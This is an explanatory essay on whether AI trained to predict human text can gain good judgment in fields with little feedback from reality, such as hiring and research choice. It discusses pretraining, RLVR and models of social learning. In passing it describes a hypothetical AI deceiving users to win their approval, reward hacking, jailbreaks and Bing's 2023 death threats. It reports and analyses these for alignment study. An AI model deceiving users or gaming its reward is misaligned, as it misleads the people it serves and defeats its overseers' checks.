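# Imitation of Human Text as a Substitute for Direct Feedback from Reality

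## Why it matters where an AI gets its judgment

Developers build large language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, by training a neural network to predict a very large body of mostly human writing, piece by piece. The model learns grammar and facts this way, but also a good deal of judgment, such as how to tell which remark will offend a colleague, whether a negotiating position is weak, or which of two experiments is more worth running. People learn such things partly by acting and living with the consequences, whereas a language model learns most of them from what people wrote down.

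Feedback from reality shows whether a belief or action was right through what happens, not through what anyone thinks. An engineer gets it when a bridge falls down, but not when a reviewer dislikes the drawings. How well human writing can substitute for this feedback affects what AI systems will be good at. It also bears on an older dispute about what goals they will have.

### Competence that converges, values that do not

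AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, two of the field's best-known pessimists, published versions of the same argument in 2022. Yudkowsky's version appeared in the essay *AGI Ruin*, and Steven Byrnes quotes its central passage in *"Sharp Left Turn" Discourse* (2025).

The argument starts with beliefs about what the environment is like, how to find out more about it, and which actions would bring about a given effect. Each of these questions has a single answer or a small family of answers. A system with a wrong belief makes wrong predictions, and training adjusts the system until the errors shrink. Training also corrects faulty methods of forming beliefs, because they keep producing wrong predictions. In Yudkowsky's phrase, reality "hits back". Systems with very different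 designs should therefore end up with much the same beliefs about the world and much the same skill in acting on them.

Goals lack this kind of correction. Many sets of goals are coherent, in that an agent who held one would still endorse it after reflection, and no observation shows that any of them is mistaken. Suppose that developers reward an AI for helping its users, but the AI comes to want the users' approval instead. As long as helping users also wins their approval, the two goals produce the same behavior and earn the same reward. They lead to different behavior only in situations that training did not cover, such as when the AI could win approval by deceiving someone, and even then none of the AI's predictions fails in a way that would show the goal is wrong. Yudkowsky concludes that capabilities generalize further than alignment, meaning that an AI's skills carry over to new situations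 where its good behavior does not.

Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), compares competence to a well that many different kinds of training push a system into, because they all teach the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking. Soares argues that a system can become competent in this way whatever it is trying to achieve. He predicts a "sharp left turn", a point at which some AI becomes competent far outside its training but stops behaving well. His main precedent is human evolution. Natural selection favored apes that left more offspring, but those apes had hunger and sexual desire, not a wish to maximize offspring. Once humans understood reproduction, they invented condoms, which let them satisfy sexual desire without having children.

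That precedent is open to dispute. In Byrnes's summary, Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace reply that people have not gone extinct, still have children and mostly still want them. Byrnes considers evolution a loose analogy and prefers to picture a designer who chose people's innate drives, left them alone for 100,000 years and came back to some surprises. The argument does not depend on the evolutionary case, however, because it relies only on the fact that experiments and failed plans can show a belief to be false but cannot do the same for a goal.

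### Three tasks and their results

The half of the argument about competence requires errors to be detectable, and in many fields they are hard to detect. A chess program can play out any game under the rules and check who wins. A proof assistant, such as Lean, can confirm that a formal proof is correct. Byrnes notes that no comparable check exists for military strategy, macroeconomics, law, moral philosophy or running a business. These are low-feedback domains, where outcomes are rare, late, noisy or hard to attribute to the judgment that caused them.

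Writing a program that must run provides good feedback. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning models on competition problems, it used a compiler to run each answer against prepared test cases (DeepSeek-AI, *DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Such a check typically takes seconds, and its result applies only to that program. However, *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that while failing a test is good evidence of a mistake, a program that passes every available test may still have faults that nobody thought to test for.

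Hiring decisions provide much worse feedback. It takes months or years to learn how a new employee turned out, and by then the manager, the team and the state of the business have also affected the result. An employer also cannot observe the job performance of candidates it turned down, which *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls the problem of selective labels. The problem begins even earlier, at résumé screening, where a recruiter who wrongly rejects good applicants may never find out. The company records used in *Hiring as Exploration* (2024), for example, showed hiring and offer outcomes only for applicants who got an interview.

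Choosing a research programme is harder still. The philosopher Imre Lakatos defined a research programme as a sequence of theories built around a common core, and called it progressive if it keeps predicting surprising facts and some of them turn out to be true. One of his key examples is Halley's comet, which returned as Newton's mechanics implied, but seventy-two years later by the count in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, after Halley had died. Failure settles little either, since Lakatos held that every theory has unsolved anomalies and that a degenerating programme can recover. A young scientist deciding what to work on therefore gets no feedback as clear as a failed test.

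The effect of poor feedback on human judgment is fairly well known. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came from rival schools, one skeptical of expert intuition and the other admiring. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition is skilled only when the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and people have an adequate opportunity to learn them. They cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that found real expertise in livestock judges, test pilots and chess masters, and poor performance in stockbrokers, court judges and personnel selectors. Kahneman had worked in personnel selection himself. As a young man in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training, and his feeling of understanding each candidate did not diminish even when the training school's statistics showed that the assessments had negligible validity. Feedback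 can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had intuitions about which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, which spread the disease and made the predictions come true.

This is a problem for the argument about convergence. If nothing corrects bad judgment about hiring or research, an AI's skill at them is nearly as unconstrained as its goals, and there is no obvious reason for different systems to converge on good judgment. One reply is that general reasoning transfers. Soares observes that humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering, and Byrnes that mathematicians built their subject without proof assistants, relying on a sense of which ideas are plausible and coherent. This reply has some merit, but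 the stockbrokers and personnel selectors on Shanteau's list had general human intelligence and long experience, and still judged poorly. Some of these fields may lack the cues that good judgment requires, in which case no learner would do well.

### How developers train a language model

Whether an AI faces the same difficulty depends on how its developers train it. In the first stage, pretraining, the network receives a passage and gives a probability to each possible next piece of text. An algorithm then adjusts the network's internal connections so that the piece that really came next would have had a higher probability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The result is a base model, which will continue whatever text it receives. *The 2026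 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence that the choice of training text greatly affects both what a system can do and what it tends to do.

All later training is post-training, which turns the base model into an assistant or into an agent that carries out tasks. In the handbook *What Broke & Why* (2026), Verma distinguishes the main methods by what the model learns from. In supervised fine-tuning, the model copies worked examples. Preference tuning, best known in the form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, makes the model's answers more or less likely according to a learned judge of what people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the judge is a program that, for instance, runs a unit test or compares the answer with a known one.

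DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early public example of RLVR, shows the mechanism. For every question the model produced sixteen answers, and fixed rules gave each answer *i* a reward *r*ᵢ, mainly for having the correct result. The algorithm then worked out how far each answer stood above or below its group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the rewards) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training made answers with a positive *A*ᵢ more likely and answers with a negative *A*ᵢ less likely. Nobody showed the model how to reason during this stage. DeepSeek-AI reports that accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

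If all sixteen answers are wrong and earn the same reward, none scores above the average, and the model learns nothing from that question. So pretraining must already have enabled the model to answer correctly at least occasionally. Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), uses invented figures for a hard proof to illustrate how much more pretraining could contribute than later training. An untrained network might produce the proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰, a pretrained one with probability 0.1%, a model after preference tuning with 1%, and one after RLVR with 30%. On those numbers, pretraining accounts for 47 of the roughly 49 powers of ten of improvement. The figures are only a guess, and Byrnes allows that the balance may be shifting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the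 model is used. DeepSeek-AI also argues that a model which copies human reasoning can get no better than the examples.

RLVR does not extend far into the low-feedback domains, though. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, it applies only where a program can verify the output, and even there it usually captures a narrow notion of quality. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) considers open-ended requests harder to train on because they can have many good answers, each satisfying a different part of the request.

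For general requests, DeepSeek-AI used trained reward models to score answers. It trained the one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers that another language model, DeepSeek-V3, had compared, so the helpfulness reward was a prediction of DeepSeek-V3's comparisons. DeepSeek-AI used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better.

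Success on checkable tasks also carries over only partly to other tasks. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) separated the effect of the prompts a model trains on from the effect of the kind of reward it receives. Training with a learned judge on chat prompts improved performance in mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics with a verifier. But models trained with a verifier reached a plateau on open-ended tasks, whatever prompts they trained on. The experiments covered only single answers without extended reasoning. Judges with learned preferences scored the open-ended tasks, so the plateau was measured in the judges' approval, not in real-world results.

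### Imitation as a way round

When an AI can't readily learn from its own results, human writing remains a source of judgment. Imitation here means producing what people would write in the same context because training rewarded predicting it. A base model does this without any wish to resemble anyone. Human writing includes accounts of hires that went wrong, lawsuits that succeeded and lines of research that came to nothing after twenty years. A model that learns to predict such accounts might acquire judgment that took people decades of trial and error, without waiting for results of its own. Byrnes expects later kinds of AI to be far more dangerous, but attributes nearly all the competence of current language models to imitation. In his view, they take a skillful step because a person in similar circumstances would have taken it.

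Other researchers want to move beyond human writing. David Silver, a pioneer of machine learning, has called for an "era of experience" to follow the "era of human data", Physics World reported from a lecture in Heidelberg. Silver and Richard Sutton propose agents that learn from measurable signals such as resting heart rate, carbon dioxide levels and test results, according to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*. Where good signals exist, these agents would get direct feedback that text cannot provide. They would still have to wait decades to test a prediction about the return of Halley's comet, and they could not learn how a rejected applicant would have performed unless somebody hired the applicant.

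How much imitation can do in the meantime comes down to three questions.

One question is whether imitating human text produces convergent competence, the tendency of differently built and trained systems to arrive at the same correct judgments. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may well agree whether or not they are right. The interesting cases are those where the writers of that text had no decisive results to go by.

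An AI that learns from human text can also learn human errors. A physician who spread typhoid to patients with unwashed hands could have left excellent case notes, in which one prediction of typhoid after another came true. A model that learned from those notes would make the same predictions, and nothing in the notes would correct it.

Imitating human text might anchor an AI's values, keeping its dispositions close to human ones as its training continues and its situation changes. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that reality shapes an AI's competence but leaves its goal open. Byrnes grants that an AI that gets its competence from human writing also picks up human-like desires and habits. The goal, which Soares treats as a free parameter, then at least starts out close to human goals. Byrnes doubts that it would stay there in systems that rely more on reinforcement learning and less on text.

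## Predicting text, imitating people and wanting to imitate

Disputes about what imitation can achieve often conflate predicting people, behaving like them and wanting to behave like them. A poker player can predict an opponent's bluff without bluffing. An apprentice who copies a carpenter's grip on the chisel wants to act like the carpenter in order to cut wood well. A base model is trained only to predict text, yet it ends up writing as people do, without wanting to imitate them.

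### What the loss rewards

Developers score a model's predictions with a number called the loss, which pretraining reduces. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For a text of *N* tokens, the loss is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, given all the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A model that gave the right token a probability of 1 pays nothing for it, a model that gave it 0.5 pays 0.69 nats, and a model that gave it 0.01 pays 4.61. Researchers often report the exponential of the loss, which they call perplexity.

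To see which predictions make the loss as small as possible, take all the passages that share some context, and let *q*(*x*) be the fraction of them that continue with *x*. The average loss in that context is

−Σ *q*(*x*) log *p*(*x*) = −Σ *q*(*x*) log *q*(*x*) + Σ *q*(*x*) log [*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*)]

The term −Σ *q*(*x*) log *q*(*x*) is the entropy of the human writing, which measures how varied the continuations are. No prediction from that context can reduce it. The other term is never negative and is zero only when *p* equals *q* for every continuation. So a model does best when it gives each continuation exactly the probability with which people write it.

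Suppose that in some context 70% of writers assert a claim X and 30% deny it. A model that predicts these outcomes with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61 nats. If it instead puts 0.99 on the denial, its average loss is 3.23 nats, because it gives only a 1% chance to the continuation that occurs 70% of the time. The loss doesn't depend on whether X is true, so the confident denial is penalized just as much when X is false. Putting 0.99 on the assertion also raises the average loss, to 1.39 nats. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how people divide, and a base model with those probabilities will assert X in about 70% of the texts it writes in that context.

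More informative context can lower the loss. Suppose half of these writers post on a forum where 90% assert X, and the other half write for reference works, where only 50% do. A model that can tell the forum from the reference works has an average loss of 0.51 nats instead of 0.61. Training therefore rewards a model for inferring who is writing and what such a person tends to believe. It can also reward a model for representing whether X is true. If X is the claim that a certain glue holds under water, repair logs and laboratory reports will tend to reflect whether it does, whatever the forum's members believe, so a model that represents the facts will predict those documents better.

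The same model will still assert X in a forum post if forum users do. What a model represents can therefore differ from what it writes. A model that had read about handwashing as well as the case notes of the physician who spread typhoid might represent the true cause of the infections, but it would still write another confident diagnosis when continuing the notes. To get the better answer, someone has to supply a context in which people would write it, or change the model's behavior in post-training.

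Sometimes a better answer may not be available from the model. A fact can influence pretraining only through text that would have been different if the fact were different. If no employer ever learned how rejected applicants would have performed, no personnel file depends on that performance, and the loss does little to make a model represent it.

### Harder than being a person

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that training on human writing does not limit a model to the abilities of the people who wrote it, because predicting a text can be much harder than producing it. (GPTs are OpenAI's family of language models.) For example, the internet probably contains a list in which each entry gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves. Whoever made the list picked the primes and multiplied them, which is easy. A model reading from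 left to right gets the product first and would have to factor it to predict the primes, which is extremely hard when they are large.

Ordinary documents can also be harder to predict than to write. Scientists run an experiment and write down what happened, but a model must predict their results section without running the experiment. Newspapers report events that perhaps nobody was clever enough to foresee. People also spend hours or days polishing text that a model must predict with limited computation per token.

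Someone who can predict another person's mistakes need not be prone to them. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who guesses what mistakes her character would make and performs them correctly, while being much more capable than the character. Training therefore has no natural stopping point at human ability, because a more capable predictor would have a lower loss. Yudkowsky adds that because predicting human text is different from being a human, and harder, it would be surprising if these models ended up thinking the way humans do.

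In a long reply beneath the essay, a commenter agrees that there is no ceiling but rejects this further step. Human brains also work partly by predicting what the senses will report, the commenter argues, and that task has no ceiling either. A physicist who analyzed data from the Large Hadron Collider needed a predictive model of the combined output of vast numbers of particle collisions. If both tasks are unlimited in principle, their difficulty cannot show that the two kinds of predictor think differently. Whether they do depends on how each one uses limited resources on the data it has. Running the same faulty process that a person runs will often be the least computationally demanding way to predict that person's systematic errors, and predicting random errors will seldom be worth the effort. Limited resources could thus push a model toward human ways of thinking in some places and away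 from them in others.

Yudkowsky answered that the essay was aimed at people who believe that training on human text cannot produce abilities beyond those of the writers. The essay succeeds against that belief, but it does not establish the claim about how models think or show how far past human ability any actual model will get. Another commenter illustrated the problem with a version of rock, paper, scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, which may be harder than proving Fermat's last theorem, but winning a third of the games takes no special ability.

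The same commenter suggested testing how much a model relies on human thinking by comparing two ways of forecasting the outcome of a news story. In the first, the model predicts the outcome directly. In the second, it predicts what a person would write while reasoning step by step about the outcome. If the reasoning improves the forecasts, then some of the model's competence comes from following the steps people follow, and those steps work for the model for the same reason they work for people. A model could combine this reasoning with its extensive unspoken knowledge of how news stories go.

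It is also a mistake to infer how a system thinks from its training objective, as Scott Alexander argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. On a simplified account, a child learns to add partly because only addition predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". When the child later does a sum, they are adding, not predicting the teacher's next word. Alexander also describes Anthropic research on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Claude tracked its position in the line along helices in a six-dimensional space and compared quantities by rotating the helices. Nobody consciously counts letters that way, but neuroscientists have described similarly strange geometry in the brain cells that track location, so strange low-level mechanisms are weak evidence that the reasoning built on them is alien.

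### How an observation becomes a behavior

Even a perfect prediction of what a person would do does not determine what the predictor itself will do. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that people and language models turn predictions into actions in quite different ways.

A person's brain predicts the coming sounds when they listen to someone talk, and sends commands to the mouth when they talk themselves. There is no simple translation between the two. According to Byrnes, people imitate each other because they want to, consciously or not. For example, someone who sees an admired friend take up skateboarding becomes more likely to try it, while someone who sees a despised acquaintance take it up becomes less likely to.

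Pretraining has no such intermediate step. It raises the probability that the network assigns to the token people wrote. When somebody later runs the model, a simple program picks a token according to the network's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so the forecast of what a person would write becomes the model's own writing. Byrnes calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior", and thinks people forget how strange it is because they now rarely encounter a base model.

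A base model given the question "What's the largest island in Indonesia?" may continue the text instead of answering. In Byrnes's illustration, it adds more trivia questions and then a request to hand in the answer sheets, since the question could easily have come from a quiz. He also defends the word "hallucination" for made-up book titles and the like, which some critics prefer to call "confabulation", because a base model's output is in effect a picture of what text is predicted to look like.

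Byrnes objects to the actress comparison on this basis. An actress expects that her character would say something, and separately decides to say it for her own reasons. Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky has applied this human kind of prediction to a system in which expecting and deciding are not separate. The two views are partly compatible, because a network could compute much that its character does not know, as Yudkowsky holds, and still have no motive of its own for writing one thing rather than another. The actress comparison would then be right about the network's knowledge but misleading about its motive, at least for a base model.

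Byrnes gives two cautions about the word "imitation". First, a model has to apply what it learned to contexts that no writer faced, and it may do so in ways no person would. He mentions jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and the death threats that Microsoft's Bing chatbot made in 2023. Second, the training text is a skewed record of human conduct, since much of it is fiction or dumps of data. A model may therefore learn what people write about quarrels without learning how they behave in them.

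### Has reinforcement learning changed the balance?

Post-training complicates this picture, because rewards can strengthen behavior that would seldom appear in human writing. Using invented figures, Byrnes guesses that a pretrained model already succeeds at a hard proof once in a thousand attempts, and he credits pretraining with about 95% of the total improvement over an untrained network, measured in powers of ten. He also compares how much computation goes into changing the network. As he understands it, preference tuning uses far less computation than pretraining and often includes a penalty for straying from the pretrained model, while RLVR spends most of its computation on generating answers and comparatively little on changing the network. He therefore describes post-training as favoring some of the behavior patterns that pretraining produced over others.

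Researchers have tested this by giving models with and without RLVR many attempts at the same problem. Yue, Chen and colleagues found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the base model, given enough tries, could generally solve the problems the RLVR model could. This suggests RLVR makes existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. However, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) revisited such experiments in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* and concluded that RLVR can extend what a model is able to reason through.

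The line between reliability and new ability is less sharp than the dispute implies. If a problem takes thirty correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right half the time will solve it less than once in a billion attempts. If training raises the success rate at each step to 98%, the model will solve it more than half the time. The base model could already do each step, but in practice nobody would have seen it solve the whole problem. In July 2026, Shen, Li and colleagues wrote in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that basic questions about how the two stages relate were still open, because researchers had largely studied reinforcement learning in isolation from the pretraining before it.

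Developers have meanwhile put much more effort into reinforcement learning. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* says that OpenAI scaled up pretraining by a factor of a million from 2018 to 2023, and that a shift toward reinforcement learning followed, with little further growth in pretraining. The claim that pretraining has grown little is out of date. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models and found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, so the improvement may not be as large for writing about people.

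OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), holds a view close to Byrnes's. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he writes that the other methods are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a predictor. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

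Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, is more doubtful about the measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he agrees that the loss helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Reinforcement learning can make a large difference to capability. In the figures that oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces from Kaplan's article, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on an index of capability and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than the reasoning model o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower capability score (137 against 149).

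In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how quickly reasoning models with downloadable weights improve when their base predictions are equally good. Their capability rose about 52% as fast as capability at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code or on web text. Ivanov cautions that it may not apply to the leading closed models.

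Ivanov's figure, that about half of recent progress comes from outside pretraining, does not necessarily contradict Byrnes's 95%. Byrnes compares a finished model with an untrained network, which would produce only gibberish, while Ivanov compares recent models with one another. Going from one success in a thousand to one in three is a small part of the distance from gibberish to a finished model, but it makes a useless tool useful. Reinforcement learning now accounts for much of the improvement from old models to new ones, but it still starts from abilities that prediction supplied. Pretraining accounts for an even larger share of ability in low-feedback domains such as hiring, where RLVR cannot supply the final gain that it supplies for a proof.

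## How text carries the results of other people's trial and error

Second-hand feedback is information about what works that a learner gets from the records of others who tried it. For example, a model that learns to predict repair logs gets some of the benefit of testing a glue under water without running the test. How much pretraining can teach about a field like hiring depends on how much of what happened to people was written down.

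Second-hand knowledge can be as good as first-hand knowledge. *Cultural evolution with uncertain provision of learning resources* gives the example of the Pythagorean theorem. Few people have taken the time to prove it, but those who learned it from others calculate the third side of a right triangle just as correctly.

### Outcomes, advice and explanations

The most direct second-hand feedback is a recorded outcome. A clinical trial report records what happened to the patients who took a drug and to those who did not, and a chess record gives every move and the result. Prices also reflect outcomes. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a price compresses a great deal of detail about production into a number that people can use without understanding the detail, as Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) recall in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. But prices also depend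 on what buyers believe, so they are feedback from reality only to the extent that people who misjudge value lose money and trade less.

Advice can pass on the results of trial and error without mentioning them. If people drop advice that fails and repeat advice that works, the advice in circulation improves even when nobody remembers why it works. The online tutorial *Model 18* points out that eating the mushrooms your neighbor eats is safer than trying whatever grows in the woods, provided the neighbor is still healthy. This works because poisoning is usually quick and obvious. People filter out much less of the bad advice on interviewing job candidates, because employers who follow it seldom find out that it was bad. Such advice may survive because it is easy to follow or flatters the interviewer.

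Explanations of failure give a cause as well as an outcome. A plane crash by itself shows only that something went wrong among thousands of parts and decisions. If an investigator traces it to a cracked bolt, everyone who reads the report learns what to change, which might otherwise take several more crashes. Explanations are therefore especially valuable where outcomes are rare, but they also depend heavily on opinion. When a company fails, the founder may blame the market while the investors blame the founder, and the failure is consistent with both accounts.

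### What never reaches the page

People write up successes more often than failures. Suppose 100 teams try a method and 20 succeed. If 80% of the successful teams and 10% of the failed teams write up what happened, the record contains 16 successes and 8 failures. A reader sees a success rate of 16 in 24, or 67%, when the true rate is 20%.

One in five attempts succeeds, but successful teams are eight times as likely to write about theirs, so the odds of success rise from 1 to 4 among all attempts to 2 to 1, or 67%, among the write-ups. Reading more of them does not correct this. With 100,000 attempts the record would still show 67%, and the reader would only feel surer of it. A reader who knew about the factor of eight could correct for it, but cannot learn it from the write-ups. A language model trained on them has the lowest loss when it gives success a probability of 67%, which is right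 for the next write-up but too high for the next attempt.

Comparisons between methods may still come out right despite the distortion if users of each method have the same reporting habits. A method that works 10% of the time would then show 8 successes in 17 write-ups, or 47%, and would still look worse than the method that works 20% of the time. But if a rival method works 30% of the time and its users report everything, it will show a 30% success rate and look less than half as good as the method that works 20% of the time.

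People don't put everything they learn from trial and error into words. A carpenter who has split many boards can feel when the chisel is about to follow the grain, but may write only that one should be careful. This matters less when the skilled work is itself text, as with a contract, because a model can learn from the contract even if the lawyer never explains the choices in it. It matters more for work like calming an angry customer in a shop, where much of the skill lies in tone and timing, which few people write down.

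Records also seldom show what would have happened if people had acted differently. A company that raised its prices and then sold more might have sold more anyway, and a rejected applicant might have done the job well. Clinical trials are more informative because they include a comparison group. In most other fields, a reader learns the outcome but has to rely on the writer's opinion about what caused it.

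### When copying pays

Even a complete record can become outdated. Anthropologists and biologists have studied this problem with models of social learning, or learning from others instead of directly from the environment. Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, imagined a species called the snerdwump, whose members have to match their behavior to an environment with two possible states. A match adds *b* to an individual's baseline fitness *w*, and a mismatch subtracts *b*. Individual learners find out the state for themselves, which reduces the benefit by a fraction *c*, so their fitness is *w* + *b*(1 − *c*). Copiers adopt the behavior of a random member of the previous generation, and in the simplest case copying itself does not reduce fitness.

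The value of copying depends on how old the information is. In each generation a disturbance strikes with probability *u* and leaves either state equally likely. If a fraction *p* of the population copies, the chance that a behavior goes back to someone who checked the environment τ generations ago is *p*^(τ−1)(1 − *p*). The chance that no disturbance has struck since then is (1 − *u*)^τ. A behavior that predates a disturbance is worth no more than a guess. Summing over all values of τ gives copiers an average fitness of

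*w* + *b*(1 − *p*)(1 − *u*) / [1 − *p*(1 − *u*)]

Rogers plotted the case where *w* = *b* = 1, *c* = 0.9 and *u* = 0.8. Individual learners have a fitness of 1.1 whatever the others do. A lone copier has a fitness of 1.2, because it gets fairly recent information without having to learn it from the environment. If everyone copies, nobody checks the environment, and fitness falls to 1.0, the same as guessing. Natural selection increases the share of copiers until they make up about 56% of the population and both types have a fitness of 1.1. The population then does no better than one in which nobody copies. Researchers call this Rogers's paradox, because it conflicts with the common belief that learning from one another made humans successful.

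The paradox depends on the environment changing, because in a constant environment copiers would take over and keep the benefit. Rogers calculated that for 90% of individuals to copy and for behavior to have a correlation of 0.9 with the environment, the environment could change at most once every 162 generations on average, or nearly 4,700 years for humans. Text includes knowledge that is at least that stable, such as arithmetic, and knowledge that changes faster, such as where to advertise.

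During pretraining, a language model resembles the copiers in Rogers's model, since it never checks the environment. Language models don't compete to reproduce, so Rogers's equilibrium matters less here than the reason copying loses value. Copying works well while many others still check the environment, but less well as copiers increasingly copy one another. If models train on more and more text written by other models, without anyone testing its claims, the information in that text will get older with each round of training.

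Rogers recognized that the model left out several things that might make culture useful, including the ability to choose how to learn. *Critical social learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) added learners who copy first and learn for themselves only if the copied behavior proves unsatisfactory. These critical learners always do better than pure copiers and typically better than pure individual learners. The strategy can fail if copying is very inaccurate, if it is much more demanding than individual learning, or if the environment is highly variable.

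The values in *Model 18* illustrate the gain. Baseline fitness is 1, correct behavior adds 1, and individual learning finds the correct behavior half the time but lowers fitness by 0.2. The environment stays the same from one generation to the next with a probability of 0.9. Individual learners then have an average fitness of 1.3. Pure copiers can reach 83% of the population, but the population's average fitness remains 1.3. A population of critical learners would average about 1.87.

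Critical learners must be able to tell when copying has failed, which is often impossible in a low-feedback domain. In *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009) explicitly assume that individuals can know that a behavior does not fit the environment without knowing what state the environment is in. An employer often cannot tell whether a way of interviewing is failing. On the figures above, critical learners who noticed only one failed copy in ten would average about 1.33, barely more than individual learners. When Rendell and colleagues gave the population a spatial structure, pure copying could spread even while it pushed average fitness below that of individual learners.

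*When does selection favor learning from the old?* found that the paradox persists in populations with several age groups, and that escaping it generally requires culture to make individual learning more accurate or easier. Pretraining meets this condition where RLVR can follow it, because a pretrained model succeeds often enough to learn from a verifier. Hiring has no verifier, so the trial and error that a model might make easier is mostly done by the people who take its advice.

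### Why copying won the tournament

Rogers's copiers imitate people at random, whatever those people happen to be doing. Rendell (2010), in *Why Copy Others?*, reports a computer tournament in which copiers saw something more useful. A team of researchers offered €10,000 for the best strategy for learning in a changing world and received 104 entries. The world contained 100 behaviors, of which most paid little and a few paid a lot, and the payoffs changed at random over time. In each round, an agent that followed one of the strategies could choose among three moves:

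- Innovate revealed a random behavior that the agent did not yet know, along with its exact payoff.
- Observe showed a behavior that another agent was using, with an imprecise reading of its payoff and some risk of getting the behavior wrong.
- Exploit used a behavior that the agent already knew, and was the only move that earned anything.

Agents died at random, and those with higher average earnings were more likely to leave offspring that followed the same strategy. A strategy's score was its average share of the population in the last quarter of a 10,000-round simulation. The strategies first competed in pairs, and then the best ten competed together.

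Innovate and Observe each used up one round, so copying had no built-in advantage in time. In the first stage, 53% of Observe moves taught the agent no new behavior, mostly because it already knew the one it saw. The winner, *discountmachine*, and the runner-up still learned almost entirely by copying, although most theory at the time predicted that a mixture of copying and individual learning would do best. When the organizers changed *discountmachine* so that it could learn only by innovating, it came last in the final.

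Copying won because agents tended to use the best behavior they knew, so copiers saw choices that those agents had already filtered. If the average payoff is 10, an innovator can expect to find a behavior worth 10. With the exponential distribution that the tournament used, the best of five behaviors is worth about 23 on average, so an agent that copies someone who knows five behaviors can expect more than twice as much. Copying did poorly in modified simulations that removed this filter. It still did well when the readings of other agents' payoffs were very unreliable, because the copier did not need to know how well a behavior worked as long as the agent it copied did.

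This is a good reason to learn from text. Mathematicians publish the proof that worked and leave out the failed drafts, and lawyers reuse clauses that held up in court. This selectivity can improve the examples a model learns from, even though it makes published success rates misleading. A reader of the 24 write-ups would badly overestimate the chance of success, but could still learn how the successful teams did it.

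The filter fails if the people being copied do not know what works. An agent that knew five behaviors but could not tell which was best would use one worth 10 on average, and copying it would be no better than innovating. Many recruiters are close to this position. Learners cannot easily avoid this problem by choosing better people to copy. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* argues that people learn through rewards to use strategies such as copying the majority or copying the successful, so choosing whom to copy also takes feedback.

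The winning strategy also took account of the age of its information. If an agent had seen a payoff *w* some *i* rounds ago, the strategy estimated its present value as

*w*(1 − *p*)^*i* + *m*[1 − (1 − *p*)^*i*]

where *p* is the estimated chance of a change in each round and *m* is the average payoff of all behaviors. With an average of 10 and a 5% chance of change, a payoff of 30 seen 20 rounds ago would count as about 17. Pretraining does not discount old text in this way, because the loss rewards predicting a manual from 1995 as much as predicting a current one, so a user may have to ask for current practice.

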